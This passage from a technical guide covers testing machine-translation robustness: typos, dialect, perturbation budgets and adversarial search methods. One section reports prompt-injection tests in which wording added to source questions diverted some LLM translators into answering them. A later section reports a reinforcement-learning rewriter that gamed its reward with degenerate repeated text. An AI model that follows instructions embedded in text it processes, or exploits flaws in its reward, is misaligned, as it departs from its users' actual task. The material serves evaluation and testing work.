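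To measure how much damage non-standard language does, the tester needs a standard version of each post, because some posts would be hard to translate even in standard English. For *RoCS-MT*, Bawden and Sagot (2023) chose Reddit comments with features such as misspellings, missing vowels and acronyms, rewrote them by hand in standard English and had professionals translate them into five languages. The real comment is x' and the rewritten one is x, so the perturbation comes from an actual writer.

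The second version (Bawden and Sagot, 2025, *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025*) adds alternative references for cases where a speaker's gender is unknown and improves the labels that mark each non-standard passage. These labels also make a small worst-case test possible. If a comment has six labelled passages, a tester can put each one in its original or standard form and try all 2⁶ = 64 versions to find the combination that damages the translation most.

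People can disagree about what counts as a good translation of informal text. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, compared the instructions given to translators for four data sets of such text. They identified twelve kinds of non-standard language and five ways of handling them: put the text into standard form, copy it, carry the effect over into the target language, leave it out, or censor it. For example, a translator could render "sooooo good" in French as "très bon" or stretch a French word in the same way. If the reference does one and the system does the other, the score falls even though the system made no error. The tester should decide on a policy and, when testing an LLM, state it in the instruction.

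Two test sets from 2026 extend this work to current slang and cultural references. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) covers translation between Chinese and five other languages, and warns that COMET often misses differences in style and non-standard expressions. *Beyond Literal Translation* (2026) contains 1,002 social media posts on 14 subjects and tests whether translations keep their emotional effect. Such test sets soon become less useful because slang changes and later systems may be trained on the posts.

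### Source text that reads as an instruction

One kind of change adds a sentence to x that reads as an instruction, such as "Answer all questions in English", which may appear on a form. A translation system should translate the sentence, but an LLM may follow it because it is in the same prompt as the developer's own instruction. Testers can also choose source sentences that already read as instructions. Both methods test whether the system distinguishes the text it should translate from the instructions it should follow.

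Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, ran a test of this kind on the systems in that year's competition. The source texts were questions, with added wording designed to make the system answer them instead of translating, and some systems did answer. Commercial online services and LLMs with further training on translation resisted best. General-purpose LLMs translated ordinary questions well but were easier to divert from translating. Systems that translated ordinary questions better also tended to resist better, though the relationship was weak.

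Scoring is difficult because an output can be a translation, an answer or neither. Miceli-Barone and Sun combined several automatic checks, including whether the output still ended with a question mark, and warned that none is always right. Their combined score for successful attacks was well above zero even on ordinary questions, so the results are meaningful only when compared with that baseline.

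An added sentence also needs its own translation in the reference. Otherwise, a system that translates everything correctly will lose points, while one that leaves the sentence out will do well. For tests of ordinary use, it is best to take the added sentences from real forms, letters and messages, but a security test needs a wider set.

### Comparing the kinds of change

Roughly, the kinds of change compare as follows:

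| Kind of change | Validity | Relevance | Ease of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | High if digits and names stay fixed | High for ordinary use | High for alphabets, low for Chinese |
| Invisible and look-alike characters | High in most scripts | High for attackers, low for ordinary use | High |
| Punctuation | High for full stops, low for question marks | High | High |
| Capitals | High apart from abbreviations and some German words | High | High |
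| Inflection | Medium, because of tense and number | High where many users are learners | High |
| Dialect and mixed languages | High if speakers check the result | High, depending on the users | Low |
| Synonyms | Low without a human check | Medium | High for finding candidates, low for checking them |
| Paraphrases | Medium | High | Medium |
| Real posts with a standard version | High | High | Low |
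| Text that reads as an instruction | High if the reference includes it | High for LLMs | Medium |

A team with little time could start with typing errors and changes to full stops and capitals, which are common, easy to automate and usually preserve the meaning. But the changes that are hardest to automate are often closest to how people write, so a test with only the easy ones will miss important failures.

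### A constraint set for patient messages

Suppose a hospital in Montreal uses an LLM to translate patients' English messages into French for its staff. One message is "The blue tablets were making me dizzy, so I stopped them on Monday." A constraint set for ordinary use could look like this:

| Kind of change | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "tablets" to "tablrts" | Changes to digits, units or names of medicines |
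| Invisible characters | A zero-width space, as in pasted text | Reordered text and look-alikes, which belong in a security test |
| Punctuation | No full stop at the end | An added question mark |
| Capitals | The whole message in lower case | Lower case for "AIDS" |
| Inflection | "were" to "was" | "stopped" to "stop", which could refer to next Monday |
| Dialect | Local words for symptoms, from a list that patients have checked | Words that staff and patients understand differently |
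| Synonyms | "tablets" to "pills" | "tablets" to "capsules" |
| Paraphrases | "I stopped the blue tablets on Monday because they were making me dizzy" | "I stopped the blue tablets because they were making me dizzy", which leaves out the day |
| Text that reads as an instruction | An added "Please answer in English", with its translation in the reference | Instructions that no patient would write |

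The critical errors listed by Specia and colleagues suggest that, besides numbers and names, the program should leave negations, days and the words "left" and "right" unchanged, because an error in any of these can change what the staff do. The same items should also be checked directly in the translation.

Names of medicines need separate treatment. Patients often misspell them, so never altering them would make the test too easy. But random typos could make one medicine look like another. Hydroxyzine, for allergies, and hydralazine, for high blood pressure, differ by only three letters. A pharmacist could compile a list of misspellings that clearly point to one medicine, and the program could choose from that list.

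The hospital should also collect past messages, remove personal details and have someone write a standard version of each. Comparing the two versions would show which changes occur together. Someone writing on a phone may well leave out capitals and punctuation and also make a typo, so the constraint set should have another dimension that allows all three at once, as in "the blue tablrts were making me dizzy so i stopped them on monday".

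## Setting the perturbation budget

The hospital's constraint set permits a typing error in "tablets", but it doesn't limit how many such errors a message may contain. A message with one error is easy to read, but if every word had one, a translator might have to guess, and the original reference would no longer be a fair standard. The budget ε sets this limit. To choose its value, a tester must first choose c(δ), the measure of the perturbation's size.

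### Ways to measure the size of a change

The simplest measures are the number of edited words and their share of the sentence. Edit distance is the smallest number of character operations that turn x into x', and *TextBugger* (2018) points out that different definitions allow different operations. Turning "two" into "tow" takes one operation if swaps are allowed, and two if only insertions, deletions and replacements are.

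All three measures can rank changes in the wrong order. Take the sentence "The tablets are safe for children":

| Changed sentence | Edited words | Share of words | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tablets are not safe for children | 1 | 17% | 4 |
| Teh tablrts are saef for chidlren | 4 | 67% | 4, or 7 without swaps |

The added "not" reverses the meaning, yet it is never the larger change. The four typos are harmless to a reader.

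Embedding similarity is meant to capture meaning. A model turns each sentence into a vector, and the tester requires the vectors of x and x' to have a similarity close to 1, meaning that they point in nearly the same direction. But in many embedding models, negating a sentence barely changes its vector. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and a negated version. Eight of nine models placed the negated version closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth placed the two equally close. Similarity to the original ranged from 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation and from 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase.

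The threshold also matters a great deal, because most of an attack's successes can depend on a generous one. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two methods that attack text classifiers by replacing words with supposed synonyms. In one film review, "riveting" became "baffling" and "ride" became "motorbike". Judges rated whether the meaning was preserved on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree", and the two methods averaged 3.28 and 2.70. Morris and colleagues then raised one method's similarity thresholds to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also added a grammar check, which had little effect on the success rate. The ratings rose to about 4, and the share of successful attacks fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

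Those thresholds apply to English and to particular embedding models, so a tester can't simply copy them. A limit of 0.98 would have excluded Cao's negated headline, but it would also have excluded the paraphrase.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 70 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 70 equally likely tokens. A limit on the change in perplexity keeps x' about as predictable as x, but x' can still mean something else entirely. When Kalikman and colleagues made texts harder to translate, their main method left average perplexity almost unchanged, at 68.5 compared with 69.3. Yet it turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today". People also rated the new texts as less plausible, at 2.8 out of 5 compared with 4.4 for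 the originals. Conversely, typos can raise perplexity sharply without changing the meaning.

Since no measure of size reliably detects a change of meaning, the rules of Δ have to exclude an added "not". The budget then only has to limit how many valid changes accumulate. Some tests set two limits. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a comparison of defences for text classifiers, caps the percentage of changed words and requires a minimum similarity to the original text.

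### How the number of variants grows

If a sentence has n words and each has m possible replacements, the number of variants with exactly k replaced words is

C(n, k) × m^k

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. The table shows the result for a 20-word sentence with ten replacements per word, and how long a system that translates ten sentences a second would need to try them all:

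| Replaced words | Variants | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 × 10 = 200 | 20 seconds |
| 2 | 190 × 100 = 19,000 | 32 minutes |
| 3 | 1,140 × 1,000 = 1,140,000 | 32 hours |
| 4 | 4,845 × 10,000 = 48,450,000 | 56 days |

Exhaustive search becomes impractical sooner with typing errors. A seven-letter word has about 80 versions with a single typo. If every word had that many, a 20-word sentence would have 1,600 variants with one misspelled word and over 1.2 million with two. Testing every variant is therefore often feasible for a budget of one or two words, but rarely for more.

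### Why a curve is better than a single budget

A larger budget can never lower the worst-case loss. Every change that fits within a budget of one word also fits within a budget of two, so the tester with the larger budget has all the old options and some new ones. In symbols, if ε₁ ≤ ε₂, then

max of E[L(f(x'), y)] over c(δ) ≤ ε₁ is at most max of E[L(f(x'), y)] over c(δ) ≤ ε₂

For "Take two tablets daily", allowing a second edited word raised the worst-case loss only from 0.70 to 0.75. The worst-case loss cannot fall as the budget grows, but the average-case loss can, because the additional changes may be milder than the earlier ones.

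This provides a check on the search. If the search finds a lower loss with three edits than with two, it has missed a change with a higher loss, and the tester should at least carry over the worst change from the smaller budget. Carlini and colleagues also recommend removing the limit altogether. An attack on a classifier should then succeed every time, if necessary by turning the input into a real example of another class. The equivalent in a translation test is to suspend the rules of Δ and let the search replace every word. If the loss stays low, the search or the scoring is faulty.

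*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends evaluating classifiers on a whole curve, which shows the share of inputs that remain correct as the budget grows. A translation tester can draw the same curve after choosing what loss counts as a failure. Suppose the smallest change that causes a failure is one edited word for the first of five sentences, two for the second and third, and four for the fourth, while the fifth never fails. The share of sentences without a failure is then 80% at a budget of one, 40% at two and three, and 20% at four. Because worst-case loss never falls as ε grows, the tester can find each sentence's smallest failing budget with a binary search, as Carlini and colleagues suggest, instead of trying every budget. A weak search for perturbations will overestimate these budgets.

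A single budget can hide differences that a curve reveals. The comparison of typos from three sources by Zhao and colleagues, mentioned earlier for a typo rate of 70%, also covers lower rates. These are the Gemma model's translation scores:

| Source of the typos | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MulTypo | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 |
| The same operations without the layout | 35.5 | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia edits | 35.2 | 28.1 | 22.5 |

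A test at 10% alone would suggest that the source of the typos hardly matters. At 70%, it makes a difference of seven points.

### Why equal budgets are not always comparable

Replacing one word changes a quarter of "Take two tablets daily" but only 2.5% of a 40-word sentence. Limiting the share of words replaced corrects for this difference but allows many more variants of long sentences. With ten possible replacements per word, a 10% limit allows 19,000 variants with two replaced words in a 20-word sentence, and about 914 million with four replaced words in a 40-word sentence. A search therefore has far more chances to find a disastrous combination in the longer sentence. Testers should report results separately for short and long sentences, or at least compare systems on the same sentences.

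Scripts differ in how much one character contains. The Korean character 한 takes three keystrokes, one for each of its sounds, so replacing it is a larger change than replacing one Latin letter. Peters and Martins split Korean characters into keystrokes before adding errors. A Chinese character is often a whole word or half of one. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so even the word count depends on the software that divides the text. The German word "Krankenversicherungskarte" is three words in English, "health insurance card".

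Counting tokens doesn't solve the problem, because each system's tokenizer splits text differently. Peters and Martins put one wrong key into every word of a Korean text and compared the tokens before and after. The last column measures how far the two token sequences overlap, with 100 for identical sequences:

| System | Tokens per word, clean | Tokens per word, with errors | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
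| OPUS | 1.75 | 2.93 | 33.8 |
| NLLB | 2.03 | 3.02 | 42.3 |
| Tower | 6.37 | 7.44 | 71.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.17 | 5.12 | 62.8 |

The error adds about one token per word for every system, but this lengthens the input by 67% for OPUS and only 17% for Tower. A budget defined as a share of tokens would therefore allow Tower more typos than OPUS. Counting keystrokes or words is fairer when comparing systems, because those counts are the same for all of them.

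Peters and Martins suggest that splitting words into many small pieces may make a tokenizer more robust. This can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern of overlap did not appear in the other languages, and Tower, despite its higher overlap, lost more quality than GPT-3.5 on the Korean text.

### Measuring the effect of more and more typos

In their main experiment, Peters and Martins tested translation between English and German, French, Korean and Portuguese with errors in 10% to 100% of the input words. They used one kind of error at a time: two swapped letters, a missing letter, a doubled letter or a letter replaced by one from a neighbouring key. They measured how far the system's COMET score fell below its score on clean text.

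To summarise each curve as one number, they fitted a straight line through zero:

change in COMET ≈ slope × share of words with an error

They call this number the COMET-slope. It is the predicted change when every word contains an error, so the prediction for 10% noise is a tenth of it. These are the results for swapped letters from English to French:

| System | COMET on clean text | COMET-slope | Predicted loss at 10% noise |
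|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | −71.0 | 7.1 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | −21.8 | 2.2 |
| Tower | 88.8 | −18.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | 0.4 |

OPUS and GPT-3.5 are only about one point apart on clean text, but the predicted gap grows to almost eight points when a tenth of the words contain a swap.

The predictions for 10% are approximate because real curves bend and the heaviest noise has the most influence on the fitted line. Suppose COMET falls by 1 point at 10% noise, 10 points at 50% and 40 points at 100%. The best-fitting line through zero has a slope of −35.8, so it predicts a loss of 3.6 points at 10%, more than three times the actual loss. For light noise, the measured scores are a better guide than the line.

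Some edits can also do much more damage than others. For NLLB from English to French, the slope was −3.6 for doubled letters and −25.1 for neighbouring keys, although each edit changes a single character. The damage also varies with the source language. For GPT-3.5 with swapped letters, the slope was −5.9 from French to English and −20.9 from Korean to English.

Model size alone doesn't explain which systems are robust. Peters and Martins repeated the English-to-French swap test with smaller versions of NLLB and with M2M-100. The NLLB version with 1.3 billion parameters behaved much like the one with 3.3 billion. M2M-100, which is also multilingual and has 1.2 billion parameters, did nearly as badly as OPUS. They did not determine the cause.

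They also found that NLLB and GPT-3.5 continued to produce fluent English as the noise in French text increased, so a user who can't read the source may not notice that the translation has become unreliable.

### From artificial typos to social media

To test whether the results hold on real text, Peters and Martins translated Reddit posts from the MTNT collection. From English to French, OPUS scored 77.5 on COMET, NLLB 79.2, Tower 80.7 and GPT-3.5 81.3. The order is the same as with artificial typos, but spelling probably accounts for only part of the gap. The MTNT paper estimates that 2.18% of the collection's English words are misspelled. Based on the slopes for swapped letters, that much noise would widen the gap between OPUS and GPT-3.5 by about 1.5 points, but the gap on MTNT was 2.7 points wider than on clean text. Slang and unfamiliar subjects may explain the rest.

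A second collection, MultiLexNorm, pairs social media posts with versions that people have rewritten in standard spelling. Between 6.9% and 8.9% of the words in the English, German and Spanish posts are non-standard. Peters and Martins translated both versions of each post and scored both translations with CometKiwi, using the standard version as the source. From English to German, non-standard spelling lowered the score by 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5.

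Testing only at high noise levels can lead a developer to install a spelling corrector that makes translations of real text worse. One neural corrector improved OPUS's translations by more than 40 COMET points when at least half the words contained artificial errors. On the Reddit posts, it lowered every system's score by at least one point, partly because it had been trained on other kinds of text.

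These figures are all average-case losses. Peters and Martins chose the errors at random, and a 20-word sentence with 10% noise contains just one of the many possible pairs of typos. A few pairs could therefore ruin the translation even though the predicted loss for GPT-3.5 is 0.4.

### Tests of newer systems

Garcia Gilabert, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA*, used the same method to test their own 7-billion-parameter translation model before and after instruction tuning. With an error in every word, the English-to-Spanish BLEU score fell by 18 to 21 percentage points less after tuning. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the scores of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models on clean text across five tasks but did not reduce the damage from typos.

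The two results may be compatible. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues measured the fall as a percentage of each model's clean score, while Zhao and colleagues compared absolute falls, which can be larger for a model that starts from a higher score. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues also used instructions that were mostly for translation and related tasks.

*Hy-MT3* (2026) reports how well systems of late 2026 translate text with recognition errors. The Tencent Hunyuan Team used software to read the text in photographs and other images, then had several models translate the result. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 52.0, Tencent's own 30-billion-parameter model 45.7 and GLM-5.3 42.8. These low scores suggest that damaged input is still a problem, but they can't show how large a problem, because the comparison has no translations of the correct text and the amount of damage varies from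 image to image.

Kalikman and colleagues' results hint that tests with random typos may overstate how much more robust newer models are. Their directed changes lowered NLLB's xCOMET score by 0.13 and that of the much newer Gemini 3 Flash by 0.11. Random typos produced a far larger difference between NLLB and GPT-3.5. The comparison is loose because the directed changes altered the meaning and some of the resulting sentences would be hard for any translator.

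### Choosing a budget for the hospital

For ordinary use, the best guide to the budget is how much real messages vary. Suppose the hospital compares past messages with their standard versions and finds that 90% of 20-word messages have no more than two non-standard words, and 99% have no more than four. It could then test budgets of zero, one, two and four edited words, and use the result for two words as its main figure. A second limit of one typo per word would keep each word recognisable.

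Before the test is run, translators should read a sample of messages with four edits, the largest budget. If they would no longer accept the original reference translations for these messages, that budget is too high, even if such messages are common. For a security test, the limit is instead the number of edits readers will tolerate. Some search methods replace the fixed limit with a penalty that grows with the size of the change, but the tester still has to decide how much change is acceptable.

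## Searching for the worst allowed input

If each word has ten possible replacements, a 20-word sentence has more than 48 million variants in which exactly four words are replaced. Testers can translate only a tiny fraction of these, so they need a search method to choose which ones, whether or not they have access to the model's gradients.

### Estimating the effect of an edit

A translation model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Suppose for simplicity that every word is one token, and write e(w) for the vector of word w. The loss depends on the vectors e(w_1), …, e(w_n). Unlike words, vectors can change by small amounts, so we can take the gradient of the loss with respect to each one. The gradient g_i shows how fast the loss rises as each number in the i-th vector increases.

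If the i-th vector moves by a small amount d, the loss changes by about d · g_i. The dot means multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results. Replacing w_i with another word w' moves the vector by e(w') − e(w_i), so

change in loss ≈ (e(w') − e(w_i)) · g_i

This is a first-order estimate, which treats the loss as a straight slope. Here it is for "Take two tablets daily", with invented vectors of two numbers each:

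| Replacement | Old vector | New vector | Movement | Gradient | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take" to "Swallow" | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 |
| "tablets" to "pills" | (2, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (0.3, −0.2) | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| "tablets" to "tabs" | (2, 1) | (4, 0) | (2, −1) | (0.3, −0.2) | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 |

The search would pick "tabs". After one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute all the gradients, each estimate takes only a few multiplications. Michel and colleagues used word-based models with a vocabulary of 40,000, which allows 800,000 single replacements in a 20-word sentence. Translating all the resulting sentences at ten a second would take 22 hours.

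The estimate is reliable only when a word's vector moves a short distance, and replacing a word can move it a long way. The true changes in loss might be 0.3 for "tabs" and 0.6 for "Swallow". A tester should therefore use the estimates to shortlist replacements and then compute the real loss for each. In one version of their search, Michel and colleagues allowed only the ten words with the nearest vectors, partly because the estimate stays accurate over short distances.

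Ebrahimi and colleagues apply the same calculation to letters, and treat insertions, deletions and swaps as combinations of letter changes. To check the estimate, they changed one letter in every word of a German test set and compared the estimated rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, and the estimates varied less than the true values. They conclude that the estimate is good enough for ranking edits, but the evidence is indirect because they compared whole sentences with a change in every word, not single edits to the same sentence.

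With subword tokens, an edit can also change how the tokenizer splits the word, which the estimate doesn't account for, so the tester has to retokenize the edited text before computing the real loss.

### Searching over several edits

Ebrahimi and colleagues describe three ways to choose several edits. A one-shot search estimates the effect of each edit once and applies the best ones together. A greedy search applies the best edit, recomputes the gradients for the changed sentence, and repeats. A beam search keeps several partly edited sentences at each step and extends each one.

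The choice matters when edits interact. Suppose a sentence has three permitted edits and the budget is two. The losses are invented:

| Edits | Loss |
|---|---|
| A | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 |
| A and B | 0.35 |
| A and C | 0.40 |
| B and C | 0.80 |

The one-shot search combines the two best single edits, A and B, and finds damage of 0.35. The greedy search starts with A, adds C and finds 0.40. A beam search that keeps two sentences starts with both A and B, so it also tries B with C and finds 0.80. With more edits to choose from, it could still miss a damaging pair if neither edit ranked in the top two on its own.

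Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam of five for their hardest attacks. They ranked candidates by the true loss of the sentence so far plus the estimated effect of the next edit, which worked better than adding up estimates alone. With a limit of four edits, a beam of five takes about 20 forward and 20 backward passes.

### Limiting the candidates

An unrestricted gradient search can pick any word that raises the loss. In the French sentence "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (Why do this?), Michel and colleagues' unrestricted search replaced "Pourquoi" with "construisant" (building). The version limited to the ten nearest words chose "interrogez" (interrogate), which also changes the meaning. A third version, which could only swap letters, produced "Puorquoi".

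For one French-to-English model with subword tokens, unrestricted replacement lowered the translation's chrF by 25%, nearest-word replacement by 19% and letter swaps by 18%. The edited source sentences had chrF scores of 73, 77 and 88, respectively, against the originals. The unrestricted search therefore did the most damage to both the translation and the source sentence.

Cheng and colleagues choose up to a quarter of the positions in a sentence at random and use a language model to list the ten most likely words for each. From each list, they pick the word whose embedding differs from the original word's in the direction closest to the gradient of the loss. This ignores the size of the change, so they prefer a small change exactly along the gradient to a larger one slightly off it, even if the larger one would raise the loss more. They replace all the chosen words at once.

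The method was designed to produce training sentences, and it adds at most 20% to training time. Its search is weak for a test, because if only one word in a 20-word sentence is a weak point, a random choice of five positions will include it a quarter of the time. A test could keep the language model's lists but try every position.

### Searching between words

Continuous relaxation lets the search move through vectors that don't correspond to any word, as an image attack moves through pixel values. The search must eventually map these vectors back to real words.

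One search method takes a gradient step and then replaces each resulting vector with that of the nearest real token. In the example, a step equal in length to the gradient moves "tablets" from (2, 1) to (2.3, 0.8). The word whose vector is closest in direction is still "tablets", so the word doesn't change. A step three times as long leads to (2.9, 0.4), where the nearest word is "tabs".

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, combined such steps with a penalty that pushes the movement of most words to exactly zero, so that only a few words change. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, argue that a translation model's own vectors are a poor guide to which words are similar, and use those of a language model instead. They minimise

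log-probability of the reference + α × distance from the original + β × language-model loss

The last two terms are meant to keep the sentence fluent and close to the original. However, the paper counts changes to a name, tense, gender or number as small perturbations. Such changes usually require a different translation, so comparing the output with the original reference is unfair.

Another approach gives each position a probability for every word in the vocabulary and uses the weighted average of the words' vectors as input. With 90% on "tablets" and 10% on "tabs", the input is (2.2, 0.9). With 80% and 20%, it is (2.4, 0.8). The probabilities can change smoothly, so gradients can guide how to adjust them. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the probabilities over 100 rounds,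 uses them to draw 100 real sentences, and keeps the one with the lowest BLEU score.

They tested 1,000 news sentences and counted an attack as successful if it more than halved the BLEU score. On one English-to-French model, their method succeeded for 72% of sentences, compared with 36% for Michel and colleagues' nearest-word search and 28% for an adapted version of Seq2Sick. Their method took about eight seconds per sentence, while the nearest-word search took 1.5 seconds and the adapted Seq2Sick took 39.

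Those success rates include invalid changes. In the paper's main example, "the Migration and Integration working group" became "working Players". The paper calls the new sentence fluent and similar to the original, but a correct translation of it would not match the reference translation, which is about a working group.

### Searching without gradients

The hospital in Montreal would probably reach its LLM through an online service that returns only text. It can still run a beam search by translating each candidate. Suppose a message has 20 words, each word has ten permitted edits, and at most four words can be edited, once each. The search translates all 200 variants with one edit and keeps the five with the highest loss. It then tries every further edit to those five, keeps the five worst results, and repeats this until they have four edits. That takes 200 + 950 + 900 + 850 = 2,900 translations,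 or about five minutes at ten a second. Trying every variant with four edits would take 56 days. Averaging each loss over five runs would lengthen the beam search to about 25 minutes.

A faster search first deletes each word in turn to see which ones affect the output most, then tries replacements only for those. With ten replacements for each of the four most influential words, this takes about 60 translations. It can miss a word if deleting it has little effect on the output but misspelling it causes a serious error.

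In *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase* (2022), Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues used a list of 2.3 million paraphrases to generate 1,000 variants of each sentence. They translated every variant and chose the one that best balanced changing the translation against preserving the source. One edit inserted a stray "'s" into a long sentence about a decision by The Times. The German output, translated back into English, was "The Times is an American actress."

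If a service limits or charges for queries, a tester can search on a substitute model. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this, mainly for text classification, in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*. They had the target model label 50 texts, trained a small classifier on groups of similar answers and searched for word changes that fooled the classifier. A single candidate per text changed the answers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in 46% of cases on one data set and 41% on another. Five candidates per text raised this to 69% on both. They also report gains on translation, where the outputs don't fall into a few classes, but most of their evidence comes from classification.

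### Hard constraints and penalties

A hard constraint rejects every change outside the permitted set, however much damage it does. A weighted penalty subtracts points for unwanted changes, so enough damage can outweigh them. Take two changes, with invented losses and distances from the original:

| Change | Loss | Distance | Loss − 1 × distance | Loss − 2 × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tablets" to "tabs" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
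| "daily" to "weekly" | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With a hard limit of 0.2 on the distance, the search can choose only "tabs". With a penalty on distance instead, a weight of 1 leads it to choose "weekly", which changes the dose. A weight of 2 leads it to choose "tabs", but it would choose "weekly" again if the loss had no upper limit and "weekly" caused a loss of 1.2.

Penalties are popular because they have gradients, unlike a rule such as "never change a number". But the right penalty weight depends on the translation system. Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues used a weight of 45 for one model and 120 for another in their relaxed search, so the same weight would not have been equally strict for both.

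A search with a similarity threshold can also return text that falls below it. Wang and colleagues stop changing words once the similarity to the original falls to 0.94. As they define the rule, the search returns the text that triggered the stop, which can be just below that limit. To enforce the limit strictly, the search would have to return the previous version. Even then, the constraint would be only as good as the similarity measure. A ban on changing numbers and negations is safer because it needs no such measure.

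### Making texts harder to translate

Two studies from 2026 show how far a search can drift when its objective has only penalties, or nothing at all, to protect the meaning. Kalikman and colleagues call their method Adversarial Translation Optimization. It minimises

Sentinel score + 20 × grammar loss + 50 × distance from the beam's average

A text with a low Sentinel score is probably hard to translate. A classifier supplies the grammar loss. The last term keeps the texts in the beam similar to one another, but no term compares them with the original.

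The search keeps a beam of 50 texts. At each step, it uses gradients to shortlist token replacements and tries 64 for each text. It then keeps the best, plus 15 random ones for variety. One version allows only whole English words. Another also allows word fragments, then runs 40 more steps that replace tokens to make the text more predictable to a language model.

This two-phase version is the one that lowered xCOMET to 0.82, as mentioned earlier. The whole-word version reached 0.86, the same as simply asking an LLM to replace two words with harder ones. Thirteen people also rated 25 texts and their translations by NLLB on a scale from 1 to 5:

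| Version | Grammar | Plausibility | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Paraphrase | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Whole words | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Two phases | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The translation ratings have margins of error of about 0.3, so the ranges for the original and the two-phase version overlap. The ratings for grammar and plausibility fell much further.

The search lost the meaning of the news sentence about the Iraq Study Group. The first phase turned it into "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today". The second phase turned this nonsense into a fluent sentence about a man insulting a woman at a market, which had no connection with the original report. The whole-word version also changed the meaning. It produced "it was my cable to assist you today", where the original evidently said "pleasure", and NLLB translated "cable" as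 "telegram". It is hard to say what a correct translation would be.

The other study, *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trains an LLM with 8 billion parameters to do the rewriting. GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several versions of a sentence, a formula scores each one, and training makes versions that score above the group's average more likely. After training, the model can rewrite new sentences without any search. The formula is

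reward = 1.0 × difficulty + 0.4 × length + 0.8 × similarity + 0.5 × acceptability + 0.2 × grammar

Difficulty is five times the fall in estimated translation quality, capped at 2. The length term favours rewrites about as long as the original, and the last two terms reward correct English. Similarity is +0.5 if the embeddings of the rewrite and the original have a similarity of at least 0.70, and −0.5 otherwise. Failing this check lowers the total by 0.8 points, which a rewrite can offset by lowering estimated translation quality by a further 0.16, because 5 × 0.16 = 0.8. The threshold therefore penalises dissimilar rewrites but does not exclude them.

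The best version was trained using translations into Italian by two systems. It lowered the average COMET score on the 2025 competition texts from 0.63 to 0.48, while the score with the same LLM without this training was 0.64. On the 2024 texts, which were not used in training, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.54.

Ten native speakers of German then rated texts and their German translations on a scale from 1 to 100. Translation quality fell from 56.5 for the originals to 41.3 for the rewrites, grammar from 69.8 to 67.1, and naturalness from 67.1 to 60.0. These ratings are stronger human evidence of difficulty than Kalikman and colleagues have, and they show that the effect carries over to a language not used in training.

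However, neither study asked people whether the new text meant the same as the old one. The GRPO paper says that faithfulness to the original was not an explicit objective, and its examples include changes in meaning. In one, "another valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people" became "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk", which changes the meaning from selling luxury to ordinary people to mixing with them.

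Both methods therefore measure how hard a text is to translate. That is useful for building difficult benchmarks, which was their purpose, but it doesn't show how well a system withstands harmless changes, because the changes these methods made were often harmful. To test robustness with the same search, a tester would have to restrict it to approved edits and score the output against the original reference.

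### Exploiting the reward

The GRPO study also shows that a search can exploit flaws in the score it optimizes. The version trained on Sentinel lowered the Sentinel score from −1.56 to −2.01, but the average COMET score rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66. The model had learned to join sentences into very long ones, which Sentinel rated as difficult but the translation systems handled well.

The version trained on COMET scores had a different problem, as its rewrites became repetitive with further training. At step 2,000 they were still varied, and the most frequent word pair, "go to", occurred 30 times. By step 3,000, one sentence about Guinness losing its cool had become nothing but "high-five" repeated. By step 3,500, the most frequent pair was "high high", with 1,965 occurrences. The estimated translation quality kept falling, so the difficulty reward kept rising. The researchers avoided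 this problem by using the model from step 2,000.

Stopping the search early is reasonable when the aim is a varied benchmark, but in a worst-case test it would make the result depend on when the tester stopped. It is better to correct the loss or the constraints so that a stronger search finds worse translations rather than just exploiting the score more effectively.

### A search gives only a lower bound

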